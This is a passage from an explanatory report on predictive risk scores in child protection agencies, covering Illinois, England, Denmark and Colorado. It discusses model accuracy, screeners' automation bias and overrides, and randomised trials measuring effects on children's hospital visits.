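A model could have the same AUC in every row, because the AUC is based on comparing one affected child with one unaffected child and does not depend on how many there are of each. In the last row, the agency would have to visit about 1,850 flagged children to reach one who would otherwise die. A model also has few examples of rare events to learn from. The Denver data contained hundreds of variables but only 432 children with severe incidents of any kind. Whether an assault kills a child may also depend on how soon someone calls an ambulance,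 which no record of the family's past contains.

A model with an AUC of 0.76 can therefore help an agency decide which files to read again by ranking likelier removals higher, even when most cases are harmless. A decision about one family requires the probability for that family, the severity of the possible harm, and some idea of whether the agency could prevent it, none of which the AUC provides. If the nurse's six-year-old scored 20 in Douglas County, the odds against his removal would still be nearly two to one.

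### Rapid Safety Feedback in Illinois

Illinois bought Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool developed by the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology, to predict the rarest outcomes. It used the state's electronic files to give each child in a hotline allegation a score from 1 to 100. The state's Department of Children and Family Services described the score as the child's risk of death or severe injury within two years.

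*DCFS says it's scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017) reproduces the Chicago Tribune's findings from the department's data. The programme put the probability of harm at 90% or more for over 4,100 children, and at 100% for 369 children, all under nine. The alerts overwhelmed caseworkers. Yet Semaj Crosby, a 17-month-old who died in April 2017 after at least ten abuse investigations, had not received a high score. That December the department's director, Beverly Walker, ended the $366,000 programme because it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (Associated Press, 2017).

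If the scores of 90% or more were accurate probabilities, at least 3,690 children would be expected to die or be severely injured within two years. Illinois had about 2.9 million children, so at Chapin Hall's rate, maltreatment killed roughly 63 of them in 2016. Severe injuries are more common than deaths, but it was never credible that 369 individual children were certain to die or be severely injured.

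Eckerd Connects replied that a score showed how closely a case matched past cases of death or severe harm, and was not a probability that harm would follow. It blamed errors in the state's data and confusing wording in the state's portal, and said it had since corrected the wording. It added that 4,100 was less than 3% of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed. In effect, Eckerd was defending the tool as a ranking and conceding that the percentages were not calibrated. A specialist team can review 3% of cases, but anyone who reads "100%" beside a child's name as a probability would have to treat the case as an emergency. Eckerd said it had recommended that trained, experienced reviewers use the scores, not front-line caseworkers.

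Walker's complaint is harder to assess. A few deaths without high scores don't prove that the ranking was poor, since most deaths and near-deaths in the Denver data also lacked a top score. Judging the ranking would require the scores and outcomes of all 150,000 cases. A later study, cited in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023), found that the tool did not reduce subsequent maltreatment, but even an accurate score won't reduce maltreatment if nobody acts on it effectively. After dropping the tool, the department began changing how it indexes and links investigations, which is arguably a more direct remedy when a family has already been investigated ten times.

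### The English councils

What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research body, tested in 2020 whether councils' records could support useful predictions. *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021) describes how the researchers worked with four councils and built 24 models covering eight outcomes. One outcome was whether a child whose case the council had closed would come back within a year and go on to need a protection plan or care. Some of the models also used text from social workers' reports.

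Before the analysis, the researchers set a pass mark of 0.65 for average precision. To calculate this measure, a researcher goes down the list of children from the highest score, notes the positive predictive value so far at each child who experienced the event, and averages those values. Unlike the AUC, average precision usually falls as the event becomes rarer.

None of the 24 models passed, although ten had AUCs above 0.65. Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that, on average, the models missed four of every five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. Adding the text improved some models and worsened others. Michael Sanders, who ran the research body, had found text valuable in an earlier study of a single borough. He suggested that changes in systems, practice and staff make written records unreliable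 for prediction.

Anyone who relied on such a model to decide which children to leave alone would miss most of those who needed help. But the models were better at ranking children than the headline figures suggest. For seven of the eight outcomes, 2% to 7% of children experienced the event. If 40 of 1,000 children did, a model with the average error rates would flag 20 children, 8 of them correctly. That positive predictive value of 40% is ten times what flagging children at random would achieve, and slightly above the 35% for a score of 20 in Douglas County. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but the Douglas tool would almost certainly have failed the English test too, since even its highest-scoring group falls far short of 65%. The English researchers wanted flags that were usually right, while the Colorado developers wanted a ranking that improved on staff decisions.

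Sanders put the burden of proof on those who say such models work, and asked them to publish their results. Hackney council in London had already dropped a commercial system for identifying families who might need early help. The council said in 2019 that the system had not delivered the expected benefits.

### The Danish audit

A Danish model called Decision Support had a respectable AUC but gave implausibly low scores to very young children. A research team inspired by the Allegheny tool built it and tried it on 208 cases in the municipalities of Silkeborg and Hjørring between November 2018 and February 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara obtained the formula through a freedom of information request for their paper *Failing Our Youngest* (2024), though the developers declined to share their code or test results.

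The developers fitted the model to about 120,000 referrals from 2014 and 2015. It predicted whether, within 180 days, a child would enter care, be the subject of a severe referral, or receive a preventive measure. Preventive measures under Danish law include practical help for the family and places in youth clubs, and the documents don't show which measures counted toward the prediction target. The formula has nine variables, and the child's age carries the most weight.

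Anyone can use the formula to work out a child's score, which runs from 1 to 10. A 12-year-old whose first referral is for skipping school scores 7. A newborn whose first referral is for a parent's substance abuse scores 6. If the nurse's call were the only referral about her pupil's family, the boy would score 4 and his two-year-old sister 2. Hansen and colleagues also describe a 17-year-old whom nobody has reported and who scores 8. This example matters less because an agency would run the tool only after a referral. More worryingly, a two-year-old in the pilot who was referred for suspected neglect scored 1, although the social worker had rated the risk at 9 and kept that rating after seeing the score.

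Age may well predict the outcome the developers chose. Danish agencies receive more referrals about teenagers and place more of them in care, and the developers counted a crime by the child as a severe referral. Babies can't tell a teacher what happens at home. The model could therefore misjudge which children were in danger while correctly predicting which would generate records, and an AUC calculated from the same records would not reveal the mistake.

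An earlier version of the model had an AUC of about 0.75, close to the American figures. Hansen and colleagues expect the true accuracy to be lower, because the developers standardised the variables before they separated the test data from the training data. With 120,000 referrals, that error alone probably changed little, since the averages would have been almost the same either way. A more serious problem would be if referrals about the same child were in both sets, as happened in Allegheny, but nobody outside the team could check this.

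The developers have since reported an AUC of 0.84 for a newer version. Legal experts questioned whether the developers could lawfully test it on real cases, and the next pilot was on hold when the audit appeared. Ratner and Schrøder studied all four Danish attempts to build models for child protection and found that none had reached full use.

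## When workers follow the score and when they overrule it

The Danish social worker who kept rating a two-year-old's risk as high despite a score of 1 probably protected the child from a bad model. If the model had been right, keeping that rating would have meant disregarding a useful score. A score affects a family only through what someone does after reading it, so an agency can't predict its effect from accuracy alone.

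Eiermann and colleagues distinguish four ways workers respond to a score. A worker may follow the score and let it settle the decision. She may adjust for its known gaps, for example by giving extra weight to a fresh injury that the model has no record of. She may ignore it, opening the screen because the rules require it but deciding as she would have without it. Or she may resist the tool by delaying its introduction or discouraging colleagues from using it.

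Case records rarely show which of these happened. Suppose the nurse's referral scores 19 and the screener sends a caseworker. She may have deferred to the score, or she may have decided when she read about the stove. If she screens the referral out instead, she may know something that isn't in the model's data, or she may not have looked at the score. How often decisions agree with scores is therefore a poor measure of deference.

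### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

Until February 2019, a fault in Allegheny County's system fed wrong data to its screening tool. Database queries returned zero when the true value was not zero, so the model could score a family with several earlier referrals as if it had none. Screeners saw the resulting score without knowing that anything was wrong, but they could still open the family's records, which were correct.

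In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault to look for automation bias, which means following a computer's output when available evidence shows it to be wrong. This bias can lead to errors of omission, such as closing a referral because the score is low although the file is alarming, and errors of commission, such as investigating because the score is high although the file is not alarming. The county had accidentally given screeners wrong scores about real children, which no researcher could ethically do on purpose, and it could later work out what most of the scores should have been.

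Screeners did not simply follow the displayed score, because they were more likely to order an investigation when that score was too low. Among referrals with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they sent caseworkers to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and to about 30% of the rest. The agency then opened services for more than half of the investigated families in the first group and for 15% in the second. Investigators did not see the scores, so they were not just agreeing with the tool.

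Screeners also disagreed with high scores. Closing a "mandatory screen-in" referral required a supervisor's approval, but staff closed 34% of the referrals with this label and 43% of those given it by mistake.

These results show that screeners did not follow the scores blindly, but they don't prove that anyone noticed a wrong score. When the queries returned zeros, the families with the longest histories had the most recorded information to lose. A screener who read every file but never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern, so these data can't distinguish correcting a score from ignoring it.

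Screeners still paid some attention to the tool. Starting the month it arrived, they investigated 71% of the referrals that a properly working model would have labelled mandatory, up from 58% before. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the agency investigates as many families as it has staff for.

The same three researchers returned to the fault in a longer paper in 2022, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. This time they used regression to allow for the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener. Of the 10,946 referrals they studied from after the tool's introduction, only about 22% had displayed the correct score. About 53% had displayed one that was too low and 24% one that was too high, although most errors were small. The damage to the mandatory label was greater:

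| | Label shown | Label not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score called for the label | 891 | 1,958 |
| Correct score did not call for it | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two thirds of the referrals that should have carried the label did not. Screeners still investigated them about as often as the labelled ones, which surprised the researchers. Most of the unlabelled referrals still had fairly high scores. Introducing the tool may also have made screeners pay more attention to family history in general, an effect that comparing scores with decisions would not detect.

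The odds that staff would investigate the 41 mistakenly labeled referrals were about two and a half times the odds for comparable referrals without the label. The families they investigated were also less likely than similar families to receive services or have an old case reopened. The first difference had a p-value of 0.02, which missed the researchers' threshold of 0.01, and 41 referrals are too few to be conclusive. But if automation bias did occur, it was at the one point where staff needed a supervisor's approval to disagree with the tool.

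This is compatible with the earlier finding that staff closed mistakenly labelled referrals more often than others. The 2020 paper compared mistaken labels with labels in general, while the follow-up compared them with no label. A label can lead staff to order an investigation they would not otherwise have ordered, but have less influence when the file looks harmless.

The researchers could partly predict from a family's data whether the fault would make its score wrong, so families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways too. They conclude that their comparison of decisions can show that screeners did not follow the scores blindly, but cannot on its own prove automation bias.

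### Experience and the direction of the error

Many of these screeners had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would be as independent. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examined 28,736 referrals that 76 Allegheny screeners handled between December 2016 and December 2019. It classed 11 screeners as senior because each had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and 300 after. Another 16 were regular staff who started after the tool arrived, and the remaining 49 were mostly temporary.

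For senior screeners, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of 0.8 percentage points in the chance of investigation, after adjusting for the allegations and other details of the referral. For newer regular staff, the rise was 1.1 points. Over the whole scale from 1 to 20, the difference is about 15 percentage points for senior screeners and 21 for newer regular staff. Cheng and Chouldechova expect two otherwise similar referrals to differ by only two to five points on the score, so its usual influence would be much smaller. Temporary staff followed the score no more closely than senior staff did, which doesn't fit a simple link between inexperience and deference.

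Senior screeners also investigated more families at almost every score. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes give complex cases to experienced staff, which may partly explain the difference.

Experience made no clear difference to how screeners responded to wrong scores. When the displayed score was too low and the referral carried no mandatory label, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate than when the score was correct. When it was too high, no group was clearly less likely to investigate. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about making a needless visit, and that inflated scores may be harder to recognise. The second explanation is plausible because a screener who sees a low score can find a past removal in the file that contradicts it, but to contradict a high score she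 has to notice that something is missing.

Judges in Maryland made the opposite mistake, according to research that the 2022 follow-up cites. When an arithmetic error made the recommended sentence for a violent offence too low, judges became more lenient, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. So a human check may catch errors in one direction and miss those in the other, and which errors it catches may depend on which mistake the profession fears more.

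After the county repaired the fault, decisions matched the score more closely. Cheng and Chouldechova estimate that, for Black and white children, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise in the chance of investigation of 0.6 percentage points while the fault lasted and 1.9 percentage points between February and December 2019. This could have happened without screeners trusting the tool more, because a correct score will agree more often with a screener's own reading of the file. The county had also replaced the model two months before the repair, and the new model took account of the type of allegation, which screeners were already weighing.

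### What the teams said in Douglas County

To learn what workers were thinking, Eiermann and colleagues transcribed recordings of 41 screening meetings held in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after its tool went live. Teams discussed 207 referrals, spending an average of 12 minutes on each, including about three on the family's history and four and a half on the new report. The county had randomly assigned only some teams to see the tool's score, and those teams opened it after their first round of discussion.

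When the score matched the team's decision, someone said so and the meeting moved on. The team usually responded to a mismatch by looking for problems with the score rather than with its own decision. Workers objected that the tool gave too much weight to old history, was too sensitive to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or lacked context.

Some of these objections were sound. A child with a new injury and no family history could well receive a low score, since the model leaves out the current allegation. Teams also justified closing four referrals by noting that a social worker was already in touch with the family or that a parent had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor.

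Other objections rested on wrong guesses about how the model works. Workers often assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score, but the Douglas tool does not use parents' criminal records. One worker thought a score was low because the family's only history was a single drink-driving charge. The county had given everyone three hours of training, but some workers admitted they had not read the materials, and some did not know which records the tool used. Workers made a game of guessing the score before they opened it, and they consistently expected a long history to produce a high number, which is roughly right.

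Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with the team's own judgment. Questioning only the unwelcome scores is harder to defend than any single objection, because a tool that leaves out the current allegation does so whether or not the team agrees with the score.

Teams had little use for scores near the middle of the 1-to-20 scale. One worker called 12 "a very neutral number". Another team, unsure what to do about a complicated referral, opened the score, found an 8 and learned nothing from it. But the chart beside the score put the chance of removal at under 5%, at the low end of the risks shown. No team discussed the percentages. This team might have discussed the referral differently if the screen had displayed "under 5%" more prominently than "8".

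A high score changed a decision only twice. In one meeting, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse because it lacked crucial details. The child had lacerations that might have come from scratching. After the team saw a score of 16, one worker urged the others to take seriously that nobody could rule out abuse. In the other meeting, the team was going to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. The score was 20, and a worker said she was not comfortable closing the report. The team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation. In both cases the score prompted workers to reconsider evidence they already had, which is a reasonable use of a decision aid.

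A regression on the transcribed decisions found no association between the score and the outcome, but the sample was too small to rule out a sizeable one. Based on the standard error, a score ten points higher could be associated with anything from well under half the odds of investigation to nearly double. The workers also knew that researchers would study the recordings, and the county has since updated the tool.

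Nobody in the transcripts tried to block the tool or treated it as a threat to the profession. Opposition was clearer when researchers asked whether such tools should exist at all. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents who had been through the system. Most participants opposed current risk models because they believed the models made existing problems worse. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and a parents' organisation, so the result doesn't show how common this view is among caseworkers generally. It does suggest that workers who quietly comply in a meeting may have doubts about the tool.

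### Mornings with the score, afternoons without it

In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a technical fault let morning teams see the score but hid it from afternoon teams. The data contain about 130,000 child-referral pairs, but the main estimates use only 6,845. The paper's abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions each changed when the tool arrived. In the limitations section, the researchers acknowledge that they could not make this comparison because they could not trust the timestamps. They instead compared referrals for which teams did and did not use the score, adjusting for the supervisor, the date and the features of the referral.

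After all adjustments, use of the score was associated with a fall of about nine percentage points in the rate at which teams screened in low-risk and medium-risk referrals. The fall was two to four points for very low-risk, high-risk and very high-risk referrals. The evidence that the effect differed between groups is weak.

An appendix analysis of 22,792 observations measures the effect of having the score available rather than the effect of a team using it. Availability raised the rate at which high-risk referrals were screened in by about eight percentage points relative to the lowest-risk ones. The paper's main finding of a small effect on low-risk referrals and none on high-risk ones therefore depends on the choice of comparison.

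Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were strongest in the early months and then faded, even though teams consulted the score more often over time. They suggest that teams may have learned to disregard the score or, conversely, learned to judge risk as the model does. Workers who learned this in the morning would have applied it in any afternoon sessions they attended, which would shrink the difference between morning and afternoon results. The model may also have become less accurate. The data don't show which of these happened, and an agency would want to know before deciding whether to keep paying for the tool.

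The county told teams to treat the score as one more piece of information and set no default, but it displayed each score in a coloured band. Two referrals just on either side of the line between orange and red have almost the same estimated risk, so a jump in investigations at that line would be a response to the colour. Haim and Vaithianathan found such a jump between the high and very high bands, both in screening in and in formal investigations. At the line between very low and low, investigations fell as the label became more serious. A more serious label should not lead to fewer investigations, so some of these jumps may be due to chance.

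### Why the counties differ

The three counties used similar models and got different amounts of influence from them.

| | Allegheny County (Version 1) | Douglas County | Western county |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A screener, with a supervisor | A team | A team |
| When the score appears | Before the decision | After the first discussion | During the meeting |
| Default for the highest scores | Investigate, unless a supervisor approves closing | None | None |
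| Average time per referral | 25 to 35 minutes, including the call | About 12 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Influence on decisions | Clear, mainly for the highest scores | Two changed decisions in the transcripts | Small and fading |

The counties differ in several ways, so the table can't isolate a cause. But the tool had the most influence where a rule governed how workers used its score. Haim and Vaithianathan describe this as a dilemma, because a score with no rule may have no lasting effect, while a rule takes away some of the discretion the agency wanted to keep. They suggest that agencies consider investigating by default when a score is high or very high, unless the team overrides this and gives reasons. They worry less about automation bias where a group discusses every referral.

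The mistaken labels in Allegheny are the best evidence against that proposal, though the evidence is thin. A rule that makes it harder to disagree with the score leads workers to follow it more often, whether it is right or wrong. Whether the rule does more good than harm depends on how often the scores are wrong and whether workers could tell. Group discussion may help, but one team in Douglas County worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a referral "because of the score". Research in other fields has found that people who must answer for their decisions are less prone to automation bias, but this may not hold if the person they answer to trusts the tool more than they do.

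Supporters of risk scores for bail in US courts expected a sharp and lasting fall in the number of people jailed before trial. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that later research found little or no fall, largely because judges varied so much in whether they followed the recommendations.

Studies in aviation and medicine have linked time pressure and complicated tasks to overreliance on decision aids. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) notes that most research on how people work with AI consists of isolated experiments in laboratories or on crowdsourcing sites, while in real agencies deadlines and scarce resources shape how staff make decisions. Yet the Douglas County teams, who had less time per referral than the Allegheny screeners, hardly relied on the score, perhaps because they saw it only after discussing the referral and forming a view. Discussing the referral first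 protects a team from deferring to a bad score, but it also makes a good score easy to explain away.

A worker can overrule a wrong score only if she has another source of information. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account and the county's database, and many could read the raw records because they had once worked without a score. Suppose the fault had kept the earlier report about the boy's household out of the score. A screener who opened the file would have found the report, but one who relied on the score as a summary of the file would not. The tool did not explain its scores, and according to the 2022 paper, explanations could have helped or hurt. A list of inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have satisfied screeners so well that they stopped opening the file.

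Workers also get little feedback to teach them when to trust a score. In experiments, people rely less on a system after they see it repeat a mistake. Screeners seldom see repeated mistakes, because the tools predict events up to two years away and nobody investigates the families whose referrals screeners close. Instead, they judge a score by whether it looks right. One Douglas County worker said that if the score was not high when a child in the family had died, there was a problem with the tool. This check is sensible, but it can only catch errors that are obvious to someone who already knows the answer.

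### What an override rate can tell an agency

Staff in Allegheny closed about a third of the referrals labelled "mandatory". That rate alone doesn't show whether people remain in charge or whether they are wasting good predictions. Suppose that 30 of 100 labelled referrals involve a child who needs protection, and that staff close 34 of the 100. If they choose well, they could close none of those 30. If they choose at random, they will close about 10 of them, and if they misread the files they could close more.

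A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If staff override only 5% of recommendations, the tool may be very accurate, or staff may be accepting its recommendations without thinking. Staff may also be relying on the same family history that the model uses, in which case their agreement adds little reassurance.

An agency would learn more by checking whether the families it chose not to investigate, against the tool's recommendation, were in less danger than those it investigated as the tool recommended. The selective labels problem makes this hard, because nobody investigates a referral once an override has closed it. Later referrals and hospital records can supply some of the missing information. A second worker could also reread a sample of overridden referrals without knowing the score or the first decision, which would test the first worker's judgment without investigating the family.

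The fault in Allegheny also made it possible to check whether staff override wrong scores more often than right ones. They did, but for the mandatory label the difference was modest, at 43% against about 34%. This comparison counts a score as right if it is what the model should have produced. Many children with the highest scores are never removed from home, so a worker who closes a correctly labelled referral may still have made the correct decision. An agency could deliberately repeat the check by giving staff closed cases with altered scores, though De-Arteaga and colleagues caution that people may behave differently when the allegation is hypothetical.

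Written reasons make individual overrides easier to judge. If a screener overrules a score of 6 and writes that the child lights the stove at night, a supervisor can confirm that a nurse reported it and that the model could not take it into account. If the screener overrules a score of 19 and writes that the tool always exaggerates old history, the supervisor can ask whether she considered that the last time she agreed with a 19.

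## What happened to children when workers could see a score

A child may come to harm even when a screener has an excellent reason for overruling a score. To find out whether a score protects children, researchers have to compare what happens to children when screeners can see it with what happens to similar children when they can't. *Better Together* reports the strongest such comparison, a randomised trial that Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran in a large Colorado county.

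### How the Colorado trial worked

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which new referrals to investigate. After the team heard the allegation, someone looked up the family in the tool. The tool showed each child's score for randomly chosen households and no scores for the others. Workers did not have to consult the tool, but they wrote down a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available.

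Grimon and Mills randomised by household, using the mother to identify it. Siblings therefore had the same assignment and kept it if they were referred again. This matters because families are often referred more than once, and children in the trial had an average of 2.2 referrals while it ran.

A coding error overwrote some of the random assignments in the first months, and Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children whose original assignment they could not recover. An attempted repair in March 2021 then made large sibling groups with no mother in the records more likely to get a score. Grimon and Mills adjusted for this, and the two groups look similar in what the county knew about them beforehand, so the errors probably don't explain the results.

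To measure harm independently of the agency, the researchers obtained hospital records from the whole state up to June 2022, including visits to emergency rooms. They counted visits from 30 days after the referral, because an investigation can itself send a child to a doctor. They then combined six kinds of visit that earlier research links to maltreatment into a harm index:

H = (1/6) Σ (xₖ − mₖ) / sₖ

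Here xₖ is a child's number of visits of kind k, and mₖ and sₖ are the mean and standard deviation among children without a score. The researchers rescaled the result so that one unit is one standard deviation. A rare event, such as a doctor recording maltreatment, therefore counts as much as a common one.

### How much harm fell

All six kinds of visit were less frequent when workers could see a score.

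| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 1,000 children without a score | Change with a score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 543 | −69 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | −34 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −16 (−12%) | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 79 | −34 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 (−34%) | 0.142 |
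| Recorded maltreatment | 12 | −2 (−16%) | 0.585 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. None of the six decreases has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the harm index, which pools them, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. For injuries, the best estimate is a substantial benefit, but the 95% confidence interval implied by the standard error runs from about 71 fewer visits per 1,000 children to 3 more, so the data do not quite rule out no effect.

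Earlier versions of the study reported larger falls in injury hospitalisations. A conference abstract in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024) put the fall at 32%. The January 2025 version of *Better Together* put it at 29%, or "6 percentage points". The second figure was actually 6 fewer visits per 100 children, since one child can have several visits. That version used only the 3,431 children referred in the first year, so that each had at least eight months of possible hospital records. The reason was sensible, but the researchers had not registered the restriction in advance. The February 2026 revision returned to the full sample, and the estimate fell to 21%.

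The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), where economists record their plans for randomised trials, lists dozens of outcomes, enough that some will improve by chance. Grimon and Mills specified the hospital measures in detail in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before the hospital records arrived. They did not say in advance how they would combine the measures, but most of the alternatives gave similar results. The weakest result came from counting distinct visits, which fell by 13% (p = 0.10).

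Much of the benefit may have come from very few children. About 1.5% of children without a score were in the top 1% of the whole sample's harm index, compared with 0.6% of those with a score, a difference of roughly 20 children. The typical child in the top 1% had a high-priority hospital visit every three months. Index values in this group ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean. If they averaged 6, 20 fewer such children would account for the entire fall in the index. Preventing such severe harm would be a large achievement, but a result that depends on 20 children could be different in another county.

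Grimon and Mills base their estimate of savings on the same 20 children. They treat each child as a prevented case of maltreatment that would have cost the public at least $62,500, for a total of $1.25 million. They acknowledge that many of the children may already have been victims before the trial. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, so a quarter of the estimated savings would still just cover it.

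Two further checks suggest the effect is real. For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, teams tried to look it up but found it temporarily unavailable. Those children fared much like the ones without scores. Less urgent hospital visits did not fall significantly, so families were probably not just avoiding hospitals.

Without the hospital data, the trial would have looked like a failure, because the agency's own records show much less change. Later referrals fell by 5%, which was not statistically significant. The trial detected no change in removals, but it had only about a one in five chance of detecting a 15% change.

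### Different families, the same number of investigations

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they could see a score, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could. So if the score made children safer, it did so by helping teams choose better among families with similar scores.

Grimon and Mills looked at the children whom teams decided not to investigate. In later months, those whose team had seen a score had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than those whose team had not. The two groups were alike at the start and neither was investigated at that point, so the difference suggests that teams with a score were better at recognising which children were safe, though the estimate is only marginally significant. More persuasively, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score,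 and on 6% when it had not. Investigators did not routinely see the scores, so they are unlikely to have looked harder because of them.

The researchers' explanation is that teams with the score had less work to do piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation. A team considering the nurse's call would spend less time interpreting the earlier report and more time on who is at home with a two-year-old at night.

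The teams' notes offer some support for this. Siblings or custody came up in 63% of discussions with a score, compared with 59% without one. Words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", appeared in 69%, compared with 65%. But that list includes words about the past, such as "previous" and abbreviations for "history", as well as words about the present, so the increase does not show that teams spent less effort on the past. The length of discussions did not change significantly. Grimon and Mills disclosed in the 2025 version that they chose the words to fit their theory after two general methods of text analysis had found no pattern. The revision adds a model that sorts the notes into topics, which predicted whether a team had access to a score with an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

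The benefit was concentrated in difficult referrals. Showing workers the score lowered the harm index by about 0.10 standard deviations when the notes expressed uncertainty, and made no difference otherwise. The pattern was the same for referrals with long discussions and for children with a recent hospital visit. This fits the explanation about attention, but these children also suffered more harm to begin with, so there was more to prevent.

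The researchers cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about the family's past. According to the AEA RCT Registry, they originally planned to show some teams an explanation of the score without the number, which might have helped to separate this effect from that of the score itself. They dropped this condition because their partner organisation found it impractical.

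The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. Suppose the score led teams to swap one in three of the children they would have investigated for a different child. Teams investigated about 30% of children, so these replacements would be about 10% of all children. To lower the average index by 0.05, each replacement would have to prevent half a standard deviation of harm, slightly more than the difference between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who did not. An investigation could do that for a child in extreme danger, but that is a lot to expect from a typical investigation.

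### Would the score have done better alone?

If the score improved decisions, it might be better to base them on the score alone. The researchers could not test this directly, because state law requires some investigations and forbids others, whatever the score. Instead, they estimated what would have happened to the children whose workers saw no score if the county had ignored its staff's judgment and investigated the 30% with the highest predicted risk.

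| | The score would investigate | The score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| The team investigated | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have done just as well without a visit |
| The team did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from the child's actual outcome | Use the child's actual outcome |

In the bottom left cell, we subtract the assumed benefit of an investigation, R, from the child's actual harm index, y. The result can't fall below H₀, the index of a child with no relevant hospital visits, so the child's harm becomes max(y − R, H₀). If R is 0.5, a child at 0.8 moves to 0.3. Nobody knows R, so Grimon and Mills tried values from 0 to 4 standard deviations, and they regard values below 1 as realistic.

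In that range, children did better when teams could see the score than they would have under the score alone, but the difference was within the margin of error. *Better Together* states in its abstract that people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation". For harm to children, the estimates support only the weaker claim that teams with a score did about as well as the score alone would have done on a generous estimate.

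The estimate is generous to the score because it assumes that no child suffers when the score cancels a visit the team thought necessary, such as one to a child with a fresh bruise and no family history. It may also be unfair to the score because it assumes that every investigated child benefits equally, up to the floor, when children in the worst danger may benefit far more. The comparison covers only one model, which could not use the current allegation, so it cannot establish that people will always add something to a better model.

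A milder form of automation would require an investigation at the highest scores, much as Allegheny's default does. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, the harm index averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control group's mean when the score was hidden from teams, but only 0.1 above it when they could see the score (p = 0.07). Teams who saw the score seem to have already found most of the children a compulsory rule would have caught. Such a rule would also have increased investigations by a fifth, according to the 2025 version. These results weaken the case for the default that Haim and Vaithianathan suggest, at least in a county where staff use the score willingly.

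### Evidence from other places

Douglas County, also in Colorado, ran its own randomised trial of a very similar tool. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published the results in 2025 as *Algorithms and Decision-Making*. According to Eiermann and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers, access to the score made teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals. Grimon and Mills add that the trial found a small reduction in discussion time but lacked the statistical power to detect effects on what later happened to children. It therefore offers little or no evidence on whether the tool made children safer.

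One reason is that the county randomly assigned the score to teams on particular days, not to families. A family referred more than once could therefore have its case go first to a team without the score and later to one with it. If half the teams have the score, a family with three referrals has a seven in eight chance that at least one goes to a team with it. This makes the two groups more alike over time and shrinks any difference in later harm. The pandemic also disrupted the trial. And the score may have had little effect, since teams opened it only after a first discussion and the meeting transcripts contain just two changed decisions.

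*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a third randomised trial, which tested a score at a later stage. Northampton County gave supervisors the score to help them decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. The trial covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later referrals for maltreatment.

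The fall in referrals is encouraging, but it is harder to interpret than a fall in injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher might have reported, so extra placements could reduce referrals even if some were unnecessary. The score also led the Northampton agency to take more children from their parents, whereas workers in Colorado investigated different children without intervening more often.

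Allegheny County introduced its tool in 2016 without a randomised trial. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), written for the county, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince examined the tool's effects on accuracy, workload, consistency and disparities. Screening became more accurate for the children whom the county investigated, but the gain faded, and accuracy may have fallen slightly for those it screened out. The evaluation probably had too few cases to detect changes in how consistently screeners treated different age or racial groups.

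These results are less secure than those of a randomised trial because the evaluators mainly compared trends before and after the tool was introduced. Allegheny County acknowledges in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that this method is less robust than randomisation. Other changes took place at the same time, and their effects cannot easily be separated from the effect of the score. More accurate screening also does not necessarily mean that fewer children are injured.

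Martin Eiermann's 2024 study is much broader. It covers 121 counties and examines models that agencies used during investigations. Eiermann and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that the effects of such tools vary across jurisdictions.

### Why the results differ

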